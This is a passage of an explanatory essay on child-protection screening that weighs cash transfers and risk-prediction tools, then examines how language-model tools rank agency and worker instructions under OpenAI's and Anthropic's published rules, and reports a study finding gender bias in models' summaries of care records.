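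There is some evidence that cash can reduce reports of maltreatment. In *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), Lindsey Rose Bullinger, Analisa Packham and Kerri Raissian used Alaska's yearly payments to residents to estimate the effect. They found that an extra $1,000 in a child's first months made the child two percentage points (about 10%) less likely to be reported to child protection by age three. At that rate, giving 280 families $1,000 each, or $280,000 in total, would prevent reports about five or six children.

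Grimon and Mills estimated that the Colorado tool spared about 20 children the most extreme harm. The two figures count different things, and the Alaskan payments went to everyone, not only to families already known to an agency. Still, the figures give little reason to think that moving a tool's budget into services would by itself protect more children. The argument for this design is stronger if prediction is wrong in principle, or if the agency also redirects some of the much larger sums it spends on investigations and foster care.

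Without a tool, screeners also have to make sense of a family's records by themselves. An agency could help without predicting anything by giving them a clear timeline of past reports and their outcomes. A timeline might save some of the work that Grimon and Mills thought the Colorado score saved, and screeners would not see a prediction that a removal was likely. A trial comparing a timeline with a score could show how much of the score's benefit depends on prediction.

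### When instructions conflict inside a language model

Tools built on language models may have no prediction target. An agency or its supplier writes instructions that apply to every conversation, and a worker then types a request. Suppose a county instructs its tool to list every previous report about a family in each case summary, and a screener asks for a summary of only what matters for the child's safety today. The model has to follow either the county's instruction or the screener's request.

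OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should handle such conflicts. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI's own highest-level rules come first, followed by instructions from the application's developer and then those from the user. Users can change the model's default behaviour unless a higher-ranking rule or instruction forbids it. If the county is the developer, its instruction prevails and the screener gets the full list of reports.

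Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, usually leads to the same result. It tells Claude to treat instructions from the operator, the organisation that deploys the model, much like those of a relatively trusted employer. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against their basic interests. Claude should also tell users when it cannot help with something, even if it cannot explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The county could stop Claude from writing the shorter summary, but Claude should tell the screener that it won't write it.

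Both companies thus give the agency's objective priority by default, within limits. The agency can publish its instructions in plain language, so workers and families can read them and object, which is an advantage over a risk score. But both documents describe the behavior the companies want, and a model can still fail to follow them. If a supplier writes the instructions, it may also outrank the workers without the agency having approved the wording.

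The worker may still have to answer for the result. In their interview study of workplace AI, Lee and colleagues use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for cases where a person remains responsible for an outcome after some or all of the authority has moved to a system. The systems they studied were mostly for diagnosis, lending and scheduling, but a screener who signs a summary shaped by the county's instructions would be in a similar position. They conclude that workers directed by a system need ways to inspect and contest its pattern of decisions over time. A record of requests that the tool refused or changed could serve that purpose, if managers did not use it to count how often workers disobeyed.

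A language model can also favour an objective that nobody wrote down, because every summary leaves something out. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real care records for 617 older people in England, created versions that differed only in the person's gender, and asked several models to summarise them. Google's Gemma emphasised men's health problems more and played down women's needs more often, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. The study tested models outside a live service, so it does not show that anyone lost care. But a social worker who read only the summary might give a woman less help, even if the council's instructions and the worker's own aims treated men and women alike.

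Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes families in its ranking of whose instructions the model follows, unless they use the tool themselves. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider the interests of people outside the conversation, and OpenAI's rules limit harm to them. But a mother whose old reports appear in a screener's summary cannot tell the model to leave them out or to add that she has finished treatment, and she may never learn that the summary exists.
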